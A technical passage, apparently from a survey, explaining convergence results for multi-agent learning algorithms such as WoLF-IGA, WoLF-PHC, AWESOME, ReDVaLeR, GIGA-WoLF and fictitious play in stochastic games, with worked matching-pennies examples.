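A smaller $\ell_{\min}$ brings the players closer to the equilibrium on each lap, but each lap takes longer. Lap time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell_{\min}\ell_{\max}}$. If $\ell_{\max}$ is fixed, the players approach the equilibrium fastest when $\ell_{\min}$ is $e^{-2}$ times $\ell_{\max}$, or about one seventh of it. Banerjee and Peng, in *Convergent Gradient Ascent in General-Sum Games*, use control theory to show that WoLF-IGA converges as fast as possible under some constraints, but they also propose a more accurate version of it.

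The theorem covers only infinitely small steps, but the strategies still spiral inward when the steps are finite and small. In matching pennies with $h = 0.01$, plain IGA drifts outward by about 13% per lap. Under WoLF with $\ell_{\max} = 1$ and $\ell_{\min} = 1/2$, the finite steps push the strategies outward by about 9% per lap, but the changing learning rate divides their distance to the equilibrium by four, so after a lap the distance is about 27% of what it was.

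### Playing against a different learner

Each player's contribution to the shrinking is its learning rate when winning divided by its learning rate when losing. The product of these two factors is the shrinkage per lap, so the players converge whenever that product is less than 1. Bowling states this result as a corollary, and it allows the two players to use different rates.

Plain IGA has a factor of 1 because its learning rate never changes, so WoLF-IGA also converges against IGA, but more slowly than against itself. If WoLF-IGA learns half as fast while winning as while losing, the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in one lap and to 0.05 in two, compared with 0.0125 after two laps when both players use WoLF-IGA. An opponent that learned twice as fast while winning as while losing would cancel this effect, and the two players would circle without converging.

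The result extends slightly beyond self-play, but only to opponents who follow the gradient. Two WoLF-IGA players can use the same update rule and the same pair of learning rates, and which of them learns fast at any moment depends only on who is losing. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* nevertheless lists Bowling and Veloso's method among those that need the players to use different update rules or step sizes, which would require them to agree on who learns fast.

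### Why winning is not measured against the equilibrium payoff

A seemingly simpler test is whether a player earns more than it would at the equilibrium, which compares $V_1(a,b)$ with $V_1(a^*,b^*)$ instead of $V_1(a^*,b)$. The two tests agree in a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies, because the equilibrium strategy earns the same amount whatever the opponent does. They can disagree in other games, as in this example from Bowling's thesis. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

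| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's first action** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1's second action** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and player 1's average payoff is 1.5. (Bowling gives this value as 2, but the argument works with either number.) Suppose player 1 currently chooses its first action 10% of the time and player 2 chooses its first action 90% of the time.

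- Player 1 earns 1.02 on average.
- Its equilibrium strategy would earn 0.7 against the same opponent, so by the WoLF test player 1 is winning.
- At the equilibrium it would earn 1.5, so by the simpler test it is losing.

Player 1 earns little because player 2 nearly always chooses its first action, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of 0 or 1. Player 1's strategy is still a good reply. The slope of its payoff is −0.8, so it is moving from 10% toward 0%, away from the equilibrium. The WoLF test makes it move slowly, while the simpler test would make it move quickly.

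If both players used the simpler test, they would never converge in this game. Player 1 would count as winning whenever player 2 chose its first action less than half the time, and player 2 would count as winning whenever player 1 chose its first action more than half the time. Suppose the players start at a distance of 0.2, with player 1 at 50%, and the slow rate is half the fast one. The distances at the ends of the four quarters of a lap are then 0.2, 0.283, 0.283 and 0.2, so the players return to where they started and repeat the same lap. With the WoLF test, the same start gives a distance of 0.05 after one lap.

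### What WoLF-IGA has to know

Conitzer and Sandholm list four restrictions on the WoLF-IGA theorem: there are at most two players, each player has at most two actions, the opponent's mixed strategy is visible, and the steps are infinitely small. They consider the third an especially strong assumption, because a player normally sees only the opponent's actions.

WoLF-IGA also needs an equilibrium strategy to compare with. Bowling argues that this is not really extra knowledge, because a player can compute it from the payoffs it already knows. This is true in zero-sum games, where each player's payoffs are the negatives of the other's. In other games, player 1 can compute its gradient from its own payoffs but must know player 2's payoffs to compute its equilibrium strategy, $a^* = (c_{22} - c_{21})/u'$, which depends only on them.

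For example, suppose that in matching pennies player 2 wins 3 dollars instead of 1 when player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, while player 1 still loses only 1. Player 1's equilibrium probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but player 1 cannot work this out from its own payoffs, which are unchanged.

A player with the wrong benchmark gets no benefit from WoLF near the equilibrium. If player 1 still compares itself with 1/2 when its probability of heads stays close to 1/3, and so below 1/2, it counts as winning whenever player 2 shows heads less than half the time. It then moves slowly in one of the two quarters when it is moving away from 1/3 and in one of the two when it is coming back. The effects cancel, so player 1's factor is 1, as in plain IGA. If player 2 also has the wrong benchmark, the players circle.

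Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result covers rules like IGA. WoLF-IGA can do better, according to Bowling, because its comparison with an equilibrium brings in information about the other player's payoffs.

### WoLF-PHC

Most learners don't know the payoffs, the opponent's strategy or an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso therefore also applied WoLF to policy hill-climbing (PHC), which learns Q-values from its own rewards and moves its policy step by step toward the action with the highest Q-value. The resulting algorithm, WoLF-PHC, uses the player's own average policy in place of the equilibrium and works in games with any number of players, actions and states.

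The learner has a learning rate $\alpha$ for its Q-values and two for its policy, $\delta_w$ for winning and a larger $\delta_l$ for losing. It starts with all Q-values at zero, equal probabilities for all actions, and a count $C(s)$ of zero for each state. On each step it does the following:

1. In state $s$, it draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi(s, \cdot)$, with some exploration.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ and updates $Q(s,a)$ as in ordinary Q-learning.
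3. It adds 1 to $C(s)$ and updates its average policy for every action $a'$:

$$\bar{\pi}(s,a') \leftarrow \bar{\pi}(s,a') + \frac{1}{C(s)} \left( \pi(s,a') - \bar{\pi}(s,a') \right).$$

4. It compares the value of its current policy with that of its average policy. It is winning if

$$\sum_{a'} \pi(s,a') \, Q(s,a') > \sum_{a'} \bar{\pi}(s,a') \, Q(s,a').$$

5. It takes a PHC step toward the action with the highest Q-value, with $\delta = \delta_w$ if it is winning and $\delta = \delta_l$ if not.

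For example, suppose a player of matching pennies currently shows heads 70% of the time and has averaged 50% heads, with $\delta_w = 0.01$ and $\delta_l = 0.02$. If its Q-values are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, its current policy is worth 0.08 and its average policy is worth 0. The player is winning, so it moves slowly, to 71% heads. If the Q-values are reversed, its current policy is worth −0.08, which means it is losing and moves quickly, to 68%.

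*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that WoLF-PHC, like independent Q-learning, needs to observe only its own rewards. Unlike independent Q-learning, it also stores a table for the policy, another for the average policy, and a count for each state.

The average policy is a reasonable substitute for the equilibrium policy because the average of best-response play approaches an equilibrium in many games, as it does for fictitious play in zero-sum games. It does not in Shapley's game, so a player's average may be a poor benchmark there.

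### Whether WoLF-PHC is rational

PHC is rational against stationary opponents because its Q-values converge, as in Q-learning, and its policy then moves to the best action. Bowling argues that WoLF-PHC is rational for the same reason. WoLF affects how long the policy takes to reach the best action, but not whether it does, provided the steps don't shrink so quickly that their sum is finite.

Bowling and Veloso's definition includes opponents whose policies only approach stationary ones. The standard theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply to these opponents, because the learner's problem changes slightly on every step.

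The usual convergence proof for Q-learning can be extended to an opponent who is still changing but settles to a limit. In each round of the usual proof, the bound on the largest error falls from $D$ to slightly more than $\gamma D$. A changing opponent adds an error to each sample, equal to the difference between what the learner can expect against the opponent's current strategy and against its limit. This error shrinks to zero as the opponent settles, so it eventually becomes smaller than the gap between $\gamma D$ and $D$. The bound then still falls in each round, and the Q-values converge to the correct values for the limit.

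Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability $0.7 + 0.3/t$ in round $t$. The value of heads in that round is $0.4 + 0.6/t$. A learner that plays heads in each of the first 1,000 rounds and averages the results will overestimate the limiting value of 0.4 by about 0.0045 on average. The random error in its estimate is typically about six times as large.

The policy then converges too, if the opponent's limiting policy has only one best response. If it has several, the policy may keep moving among them, as fictitious play does against a fair coin. In that case WoLF-PHC meets only the weaker form of rationality.

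Wei and colleagues say that their algorithm can also handle opponents whose strategies converge, but they prove only the simpler case of a stationary opponent. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* covers opponents whose strategies become stationary only in the limit.

### Why convergence remains unproved

Nobody has extended the convergence proof for WoLF-IGA to WoLF-PHC, whose convergence Bowling and Veloso supported with experiments. The economics survey lists WoLF-PHC in its summary table as convergent in two-player, two-action games, but the proof the survey cites in its text is for WoLF-IGA.

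An idealized version of WoLF-PHC does converge in matching pennies. In this version, both players' Q-values are always accurate, their average policies are exactly fifty-fifty, and their steps are infinitely small. PHC moves at a constant speed, so the path in each quadrant is a straight line. With $\delta_w$ at half of $\delta_l$, the winning player moves half as far from its equilibrium strategy as the losing player moves back toward its own. The distance from equilibrium therefore halves in each quadrant, and one lap reduces it from 0.2 to 0.0125. WoLF-IGA takes two laps to get that close.

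The real algorithm differs from this version in several ways:

- **The Q-values lag.** This pushes the path outward, as it does for PHC. Bowling advises against changing the policy faster than the Q-values can follow.
- **The average is not the equilibrium.** A wrong benchmark stops helping once the path is closer to the equilibrium than the benchmark is. The path should therefore stop shrinking at about that distance until the average improves.
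- **The steps have a finite size.** PHC takes steps of the same size even when two actions are almost equally good, so with fixed rates it would keep stepping back and forth across a mixed equilibrium. The rates must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The right ratio between the two rates is also unknown. Because a game with three players seemed to need a larger ratio, Bowling suggested letting $\delta_l/\delta_w$ grow without limit, for example by setting $\delta_l = 1/t^{0.9}$ and $\delta_w = 1/t$. This ratio grows slowly, reaching about 4 after a million steps and 10 after ten billion.

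The proof is also hard to extend to larger games. With two players and two actions, it has to consider only a few kinds of dynamics, but Bowling expects their number to grow exponentially with the number of players and actions, so the same method is unlikely to work. Hart and Mas-Colell's result doesn't settle whether WoLF-PHC converges, because it applies to rules that depend only on a player's own payoffs and the current strategies. WoLF-PHC never uses the other players' payoffs, but it remembers an average of its past policies.

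## Algorithms with proofs for larger repeated games

The convergence proof for WoLF-IGA covers games with two players and two actions each, and it assumes that the players know their own equilibrium strategies. This assumption is hard to drop because no smooth, deterministic learning rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can reach equilibrium in every game.

### Uncoupled dynamics

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied learning in continuous time. In their notation, an uncoupled rule has the form

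$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x; u_i),$$

where $x$ lists every player's current mixed strategy and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff table. IGA is one example. Coupled rules can converge easily. If every player moves in a straight line toward the game's equilibrium, they all arrive, but finding that equilibrium takes everyone's payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof assumes that the rule is smooth and that small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. It assumes nothing about the players' aims, so the result doesn't depend on players following gradients or best responses.

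One of their counterexamples is Jordan's three-player game. The players sit in a circle, each chooses between two actions, and each earns a dollar for choosing differently from the next player. The only equilibrium is for all three to play fifty-fifty. The argument goes as follows:

1. Change one payoff, so that player 3 earns \$1.08 instead of \$1 when it succeeds with its first action. Player 3 is now indifferent only if player 1 chooses its first action about 52% of the time, so the equilibrium moves to 52%, 50% and 50%.
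2. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled player 1 must therefore also rest at 52% in the original game, where 52% is wrong.
4. The same holds for other values near 50% and for the other two players. When the others are at fifty-fifty, a player's own deviation never makes it move, so every derivative $\partial F_i / \partial x_i$ is zero at the equilibrium.
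5. Those derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix that governs small deviations. The deviations die out only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, but the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero.

IGA's circling in matching pennies is an example of this, since neither player's deviation affects its own movement. Three IGA players in Jordan's game do worse, because although they return to equilibrium if they all deviate by the same amount, any difference between their deviations grows.

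In the other counterexample, two players each pick a point in a disk. Near the center, each player's best response is the point twice as far out as the other's, in the same direction. Farther out, the best response is also rotated, so the center is the only equilibrium. Player 1 can't distinguish this game from one in which player 2 wants to stay where it is. In that game a convergent rule must take player 1 to its best response, so it must move player 1 the same way here. The same argument applies to player 2, so each player moves toward a point twice as far out as the other's, and the center is unstable.

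Uncoupled rules can still work in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. They can also lead players to correlated equilibria, which allow a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude, half-jokingly, that there must be coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning.

### What chance and memory add

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let players choose at random and remember past rounds. The players see everyone's actions but know only their own payoffs.

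Players who remember only the last round may never reach a pure equilibrium, even in games that have one. A player whose current action is a best response has to repeat it, because for some payoffs of the other players the current actions are the only equilibrium. In one game with two players and three actions each, at most one player can therefore change actions at a time, and these changes never lead to the pure equilibrium.

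Players can reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one, by remembering only the last two rounds. A player repeats its action if no one changed actions between those rounds and its own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise it chooses at random. The players eventually play a pure equilibrium twice in a row and then keep playing it. If two players have ten actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, this takes about 10,000 rounds.

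Mixed equilibria require longer memory, and players with fixed memory can reach only approximate equilibria. The players choose actions at random until the same block of $K$ rounds occurs twice in a row. Each player then checks whether its action frequencies in the block are nearly a best response to the others' frequencies. If any player's are not, that player breaks the pattern and the search resumes. Otherwise, each player adopts its frequencies as its mixed strategy forever.

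The last step requires players to store the block. A player who recalls only the last $R$ rounds can't do this, because chance eventually produces a run of actions that fits the equilibrium of a different game, and the player must then behave as if it were in that game.

This is exhaustive search rather than learning in the usual sense. In matching pennies, the proof's formula sets the block length at 40 rounds to get players within 20 cents of a best response. Random play repeats a given block about once in $10^{24}$ attempts.

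The rule is not rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense either. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies uses it against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time. If both happen to show tails for long enough, player 1 commits to tails and loses an average of 40 cents a round from then on.

### A barrier for players who know every payoff

A later theorem applies even to coupled rules. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) considered rules that change the players' strategies continuously and without chance, and leave them unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. They showed that no such rule converges to the equilibria of the following game, where each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

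| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop with six corners: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Along each side, one player shifts between two actions that earn the same payoff. The set of all strategy pairs is a solid four-dimensional block with no hole. A rule that steadily drew every point toward the loop would have to squeeze the block into a thin ring, which is impossible without tearing it.

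For convergence to count as steady, Milionis and colleagues require a quantity that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them. This excludes, for example, a disk in which every point drifts upward and stops at the rim. Every point ends up on the rim, but a tiny push at the bottom sends it back across the disk, and more tiny pushes can move it down along the rim again. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that rules that converge only in this fragile sense do exist for the game above.

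The game is also degenerate, meaning that its loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works for every nondegenerate game. The players choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it, slowing as the total gain from deviating shrinks, so that they stop at any equilibrium on the way. But they must first find an equilibrium, which may take exponential time.

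Settling for approximate equilibria doesn't remove the barrier entirely. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) identifies games, not all of them degenerate, in which no rule converges to strategies within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, under the stronger assumption that the rule stays put at every approximate equilibrium. The method works for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

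Biggar and colleagues asked whether a convergent rule for nondegenerate games could be fast to compute at each step. They conjectured that such a rule for all these games would give an efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, which is considered unlikely to exist. They proved that fast rules from three families, including the straight-line one, would have similarly unlikely consequences. The general question is still open. The known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't settle it, because a rule with fast steps might still need exponentially many of them.

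### AWESOME

Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME avoids these barriers because its players know all the payoffs, remember past play and sometimes choose at random. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It was the first algorithm proven both to learn a best response to fixed opponents and to converge in self-play, in games with any finite number of players and actions.

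Play is divided into epochs of many rounds, and the learner keeps its strategy fixed within each epoch:

1. Before play begins, the learner computes a Nash equilibrium. It starts by playing its part of that equilibrium.
2. At the end of each epoch, it compares every player's action frequencies, including its own, with the equilibrium. If any frequency is off by more than a threshold $\varepsilon_e$, it rejects the hypothesis that everyone is playing the equilibrium. It then picks one of its actions at random and plays only that.
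3. From then on, it tests whether everyone is stationary by comparing each player's frequencies with those of the previous epoch, using a second threshold $\varepsilon_s$. It skips the first comparison, because it has just changed its own strategy.
4. It also checks whether another action would have earned more against the others' latest frequencies. If the difference exceeds a safety margin, it switches.
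5. If the stationarity test fails for any player, the learner forgets everything except the equilibrium and starts again.

A switch in step 4 normally leads to a restart, because the learner's own frequencies change completely and fail the next test. The learner therefore settles on a best response by picking it at random. Later checks either confirm the choice or trigger a restart.

The thresholds must shrink, or the learner would never notice small deviations from equilibrium. The epochs must also get longer, because a player who tosses a fair coin will sometimes get unusual frequencies and, with epochs of fixed length, would eventually fail a test by chance.

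Conitzer and Sandholm give a formula for choosing the epoch lengths. For matching pennies with $\varepsilon_s = 1/t$ in epoch $t$, the first four epochs last 32, 227, 864 and 2,359 rounds, while $\varepsilon_e$ falls from 1/2 to 1/5. With this schedule, players who all play the equilibrium have at least a 32% chance of never failing a test, even over infinitely many epochs.

**Best response to fixed opponents.** After any restart, the opponents' action frequencies have a positive chance of staying close enough to their true strategies forever. The learner also has a positive chance of picking a best response, and the safety margin then keeps it from switching. It can't stay forever on anything worse, because the margin eventually shrinks below the loss and triggers a switch and a restart. Each restart succeeds with at least some fixed probability, so one eventually succeeds. The proof also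 covers opponents who change at first but eventually stop.

**Convergence in self-play.** Each player tests its own frequencies as well as the others', so all the players apply the same tests to the same public actions, and they reject hypotheses and restart together. After every restart there is a positive chance that all of them pass every equilibrium test and keep playing the equilibrium. They can also settle elsewhere if their random picks form a pure equilibrium. In the coin game that pays both players for matching, two learners who precomputed the fair-coin equilibrium might fail a test by chance and both pick heads. They would then keep showing heads and earn twice what the fair-coin equilibrium pays.

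The players must precompute the same equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this reasonable for players who run the same algorithm. If the game has finitely many equilibria, players could instead choose one at random after each restart, so that they sometimes choose the same one.

The guarantees give little indication of how long learning takes. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time. With the schedule above, the learner rejects the equilibrium hypothesis after about 3,500 or 8,700 rounds. It then has a 50% chance of settling on tails, which loses an average of 40 cents a round. Heads would earn 80 cents more per round, but the safety margin doesn't fall below that until more than 100,000 rounds have passed. The learner keeps playing tails until then and restarts soon afterwards.

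Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that the algorithm computes its equilibrium separately instead of reaching it through learning. The learner has to find out whether its opponents are playing that equilibrium, playing some other fixed strategy, or still changing their strategies.

### ReDVaLeR

AWESOME may restart forever against opponents who never settle and don't use AWESOME themselves, and it has no payoff guarantee in that case. Banerjee and Peng (2004), in *Performance Bounded Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Interactions*, tried to add one with ReDVaLeR, or "Replicator Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate". If $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$ and $V_j$ its expected payoff against the others' current strategies, a player follows

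$$\frac{d\pi_j}{dt} = \pi_j \left( l_j V_j - \sum_k l_k \pi_k V_k \right).$$

This is the ordinary replicator dynamic when every $l_j = 1$, and it makes an action more likely when that action earns more than the player's average. ReDVaLeR sets every $l_j = 1$ when the other players' strategies are not changing. Otherwise it sets $l_j = 1 + \sigma$ for actions the player uses less than in a given equilibrium and $l_j = 1 - \sigma$ for the rest, where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1.

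This resembles WoLF, but it can change the direction of learning as well as the speed, pulling players directly toward the equilibrium it was given. If a player of matching pennies shows heads 80% of the time just as its opponent passes through fifty-fifty, both actions earn the same, so WoLF-IGA would not change the player's strategy. ReDVaLeR requires non-negative payoffs, so we add a dollar to each payoff, which makes both actions worth \$1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability of heads then falls at a rate of 0.032. If we had added \$10 instead, it would fall ten times as fast, although the game is strategically the same.

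The proof of convergence measures each player's distance from equilibrium by $\sum_j \pi^*_j \log(\pi^*_j / \pi_j)$, where $\pi^*$ is its equilibrium strategy. If $S$ is the sum of these distances over all players $i$, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} (\pi_{ij} - \pi^*_{ij}) V_{ij} \; - \; \sigma \sum_{i,j} |\pi_{ij} - \pi^*_{ij}| V_{ij}.$$

The first sum is the change under the ordinary replicator dynamic. In a two-player zero-sum game it is never positive, so any positive $\sigma$ makes the distance shrink. In other games it can be positive, so Banerjee and Peng set $\sigma = 1$. The terms for overused actions then cancel, and those for underused actions are all negative, so the players converge in games of any size.

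Their regret bound, by contrast, needs a small $\sigma$. It guarantees a player a fraction $(1-\sigma)/(1+\sigma)$ of what the best fixed action would have earned, minus a constant. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, this becomes a no-regret guarantee, but at $\sigma = 1$ it guarantees nothing. In Shapley's game, their simulations converged only for $\sigma$ of at least 1/3, where the guaranteed fraction is at most one half. The theorems therefore don't give a single value of $\sigma$ that guarantees both convergence and no regret in every game.

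ReDVaLeR also meets the best-response requirement, because the ordinary replicator dynamic finds a best response to a fixed opponent. But players have to see each other's mixed strategies to know which rates to use. In *Generalized Multiagent Learning with Performance Bound*, Banerjee and Peng (2007) present a successor that is, to their knowledge, the first no-regret algorithm with guaranteed policy convergence in Shapley's game.

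### GIGA-WoLF

GIGA-WoLF, which Bowling introduced in 2004, doesn't require a known equilibrium. It builds on GIGA, Martin Zinkevich's extension of gradient ascent to any number of actions. GIGA moves the strategy $x$ in the direction of the reward list $r$, then replaces the result with the nearest valid probability distribution, an operation written $P$. GIGA has no regret, but its strategies cycle in matching pennies instead of converging.

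GIGA-WoLF keeps a second strategy $z$ that learns at a third of the speed. Each round, with step size $\eta$, the learner calculates

$$\hat{x} = P(x + \eta r), \qquad z' = P(z + \eta r / 3), \qquad x' = \hat{x} + \delta (z' - \hat{x}),$$

where $\delta$ limits the last correction to the distance that $z$ has just moved. The new strategies are $x'$ and $z'$, and the learner plays $x'$.

Suppose the learner's strategy $x$ shows heads 70% of the time, the slow strategy $z$ shows heads 60% of the time, heads earns 0.2 and tails −0.2, and $\eta = 0.03$. The gradient step takes $x$ to 70.6% and $z$ to 60.2%. The correction then moves $x$ back toward $z$ by 0.2 points, to 70.4%. If the rewards are reversed, the gradient step takes $x$ to 69.4%, and the correction moves it another 0.2 points, to 69.2%. The learner moves twice as far in the second case, where $x$ earns less than $z$ would. The slow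 strategy therefore has the same role as the equilibrium in WoLF-IGA.

Bowling proved that GIGA-WoLF has no regret in games of any size. The strategy $z$ has no regret because it is ordinary GIGA with smaller steps, and Bowling bounded how much less $x$ can earn than $z$. Total regret therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret goes to zero.

The convergence proof covers only two-player, two-action games in which one player uses GIGA-WoLF and the other uses GIGA. Bowling's case-by-case method would have required too many cases to prove convergence in self-play, so he tested self-play only in experiments. It converged in most of his test games but not in Shapley's game, where both players earned more than any fixed action would have. He suggested a new criterion, negative non-convergence regret, under which a no-regret learner must either converge or have negative regret.

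GIGA-WoLF is uncoupled, but the 2003 theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The theorem covers rules that depend only on current strategies, and GIGA-WoLF also stores $z$. Hart and Mas-Colell noted in 2006 that other uncoupled procedures with similarly enlarged memory converge in some classes of games.

### Weighted Policy Learner

In *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, Abdallah and Lesser (2008) object that a WoLF player can't tell whether it is winning without knowing its equilibrium strategy. Their Weighted Policy Learner (WPL) needs only the player's own rewards. It scales each gradient step by how far the probability can still move in that direction. In a two-action game, a player who shows heads with probability $a$ multiplies a step that raises $a$ by $1 - a$ and a step that lowers it by $a$. At 80% heads, the probability moves up at 0.2 times the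 normal speed and down at 0.8 times.

In matching pennies this has the same effect as WoLF, because a player moves slowly away from fifty-fifty and quickly back. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' deviations from one half, and the steps are infinitely small, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = -8\,|xy|\,(|x| + |y|).$$

The distance keeps falling, but each lap removes a smaller fraction of it, because the two speeds are nearly equal close to fifty-fifty.

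WPL is harder to analyze when the equilibrium is not at one half. If the equilibrium is one third heads, a player at 40% heads moves away from it at 0.6 times the normal speed and back toward it at only 0.4 times. Below one third, the weights favor returning. Abdallah and Lesser tried to prove convergence for two-player, two-action games but could not solve the non-linear equations analytically. They solved them numerically and ran experiments, in which WPL also converged in Shapley's game.

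WPL is also uncoupled, so the first part of the argument from Jordan's game applies to it, and a player can't correct its own deviation while the others are at equilibrium. The rest of the proof requires a smooth rule, but WPL's weights jump when the gradient changes sign, so the 2003 theorem doesn't strictly rule out its convergence.

The table compares what these algorithms require with what their proofs establish.

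| Algorithm | Games covered by the proofs | What a player must know or observe | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell's search with stored blocks | Any repeated game with bounded payoffs | Own payoffs, everyone's actions | Convergence to an approximate equilibrium when all players use it |
| AWESOME | Any repeated game | All payoffs, a shared equilibrium, everyone's actions | Best response to opponents who eventually stop changing; convergence in self-play |
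| ReDVaLeR | Any repeated game with non-negative payoffs | Own payoffs, a shared equilibrium, the others' mixed strategies | Best response to stationary opponents; convergence in self-play at $\sigma = 1$; no regret as $\sigma$ approaches 0 |
| GIGA-WoLF | Any repeated game for regret; two players and two actions for convergence | The reward each action would have earned | No regret; convergence against GIGA |
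| WPL | None | Own rewards | Nothing; numerical solutions and experiments support convergence |

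## Independent learners in stochastic games

AWESOME, GIGA-WoLF and the other algorithms for repeated games learn to play a payoff table that stays the same in every round. In a game with several states, an action also affects which state comes next, so its worth depends on how the players will behave there. If $V_i(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ to player $i$, the players in effect face a separate matrix game in every state $s$, with payoffs

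$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, V_i(s').$$

The rewards $R_i$ are fixed, but $V_i$ changes whenever someone learns in a later state.

Suppose two players play matching pennies in state 1. If both show heads, they move to state 2, and any other outcome ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, two heads give player 1 a total of $1 + 0.9 \, V_1(2)$, where $V_1(2)$ is the value of state 2 to player 1. Two tails give player 1 a payoff of 1, a mismatch gives −1, and player 2's payoffs are the negatives. If $V_1(2)$ is −1, both players show heads 65% of the time in state 1's equilibrium. If player 1 then improves in state 2 until $V_1(2)$ is 1, that share falls to 41%, although the immediate payoffs and transitions in state 1 have not changed.

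Averaging, which turns the cycles of fictitious play into an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games, is also less useful in stochastic games. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that the proofs for averaging depend on a convexity that these games lack. For example, suppose an agent earns a dollar only if it chooses "continue" in two states in a row. A policy that always continues earns a dollar and one that never does earns nothing, so their average payoff is 50 cents. But a policy that averages their action probabilities continues half the time in each state and earns only 25 cents on average.

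Daskalakis and colleagues also cite results that Anne Condon published in 1990 on games where only one player can move in each state. Two players can cycle forever if each computes an exact best response to the other's current policy at every step. They can also cycle if both use policy iteration, which switches to whichever action looks better in every state. They converge if one player uses policy iteration while the other computes a full best response each time, so it can help for one player to adapt faster than the other.

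### Fast strategies and slow values

Most convergence proofs for independent learners in stochastic games rely on each player learning at two speeds. A player adapts its strategy quickly to what its opponent does in a state, and slowly revises its estimate of the state's value. The payoffs hardly change while the players adapt their strategies, so the players are close to playing a repeated matrix game. Their strategies have adjusted by the time the values change noticeably.

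Ozdaglar and colleagues compare this to models in evolutionary game theory in which people's choices change faster than their preferences. In zero-sum games, it also connects learning to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for computing equilibria. The method starts from any guess of the state values, builds a payoff table for each state, solves each table as a matrix game, and uses the resulting values as the next guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Minimax-Q does this computation from samples and ignores the opponent's play. Two-timescale learners replace the solving step with actual play. If they reach an equilibrium of the current table, they can learn its value from their own payoffs.

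### Fictitious play with several states

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, built such a learner out of fictitious play. Each player knows its own rewards and the transition probabilities and sees the opponent's actions, but it doesn't know the opponent's payoffs or even that the game is zero-sum. For every state, player 1 keeps a belief $b(s)$ about player 2's mixed strategy and a table $Q(s, a_1, a_2)$. When the game is in state $s$ for the $c$-th time, it does the following:

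1. It plays the action $a_1$ with the highest expected value $\sum_{a_2} b(s,a_2) \, Q(s,a_1,a_2)$.
2. It sees player 2's action and moves $b(s)$ toward it by a fraction $\alpha_c$ of the distance.
3. It moves every entry of $Q(s,\cdot)$ by a fraction $\beta_c$ toward $R_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, v(s')$, where $v(s')$ is the most that player 1 could expect in $s'$ given its belief about player 2 there.

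The ratio $\beta_c / \alpha_c$ must go to zero. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used $\alpha_c = 1/(c+1)^{0.51}$ and $\beta_c = 1/(c+1)$. After 100 visits to a state, the belief moves about ten times as fast as the values, and after 10,000 visits about 90 times as fast.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the players' tables stop being zero-sum. Suppose that in matching pennies each player believes that the other shows heads 70% of the time. Player 1 expects 40 cents from heads and player 2 expects 40 cents from tails, so their estimates add to 80 cents in a game whose payoffs add to zero. Both players then use these optimistic estimates in the tables of earlier states. Fictitious play need not converge in games that are not zero-sum, so the usual theorem does not apply.

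Sayin and colleagues showed that this discrepancy shrinks to zero. Let $D$ be the largest absolute value of $Q_1 + Q_2$ over all states and actions, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two players' tables.

1. Consider one state while the tables stand still, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be what the players expect to earn with their best replies $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$. Each belief moves toward the action the other player is taking, so in continuous time $h_1 + h_2$ changes at the rate $Q_1(a^*) + Q_2(a^*) - (h_1 + h_2)$. The first two terms add up to at most $D$, so $h_1 + h_2$ falls until it is below $\lambda D$, for any $\lambda$ greater than 1. It can never be below $-D$.
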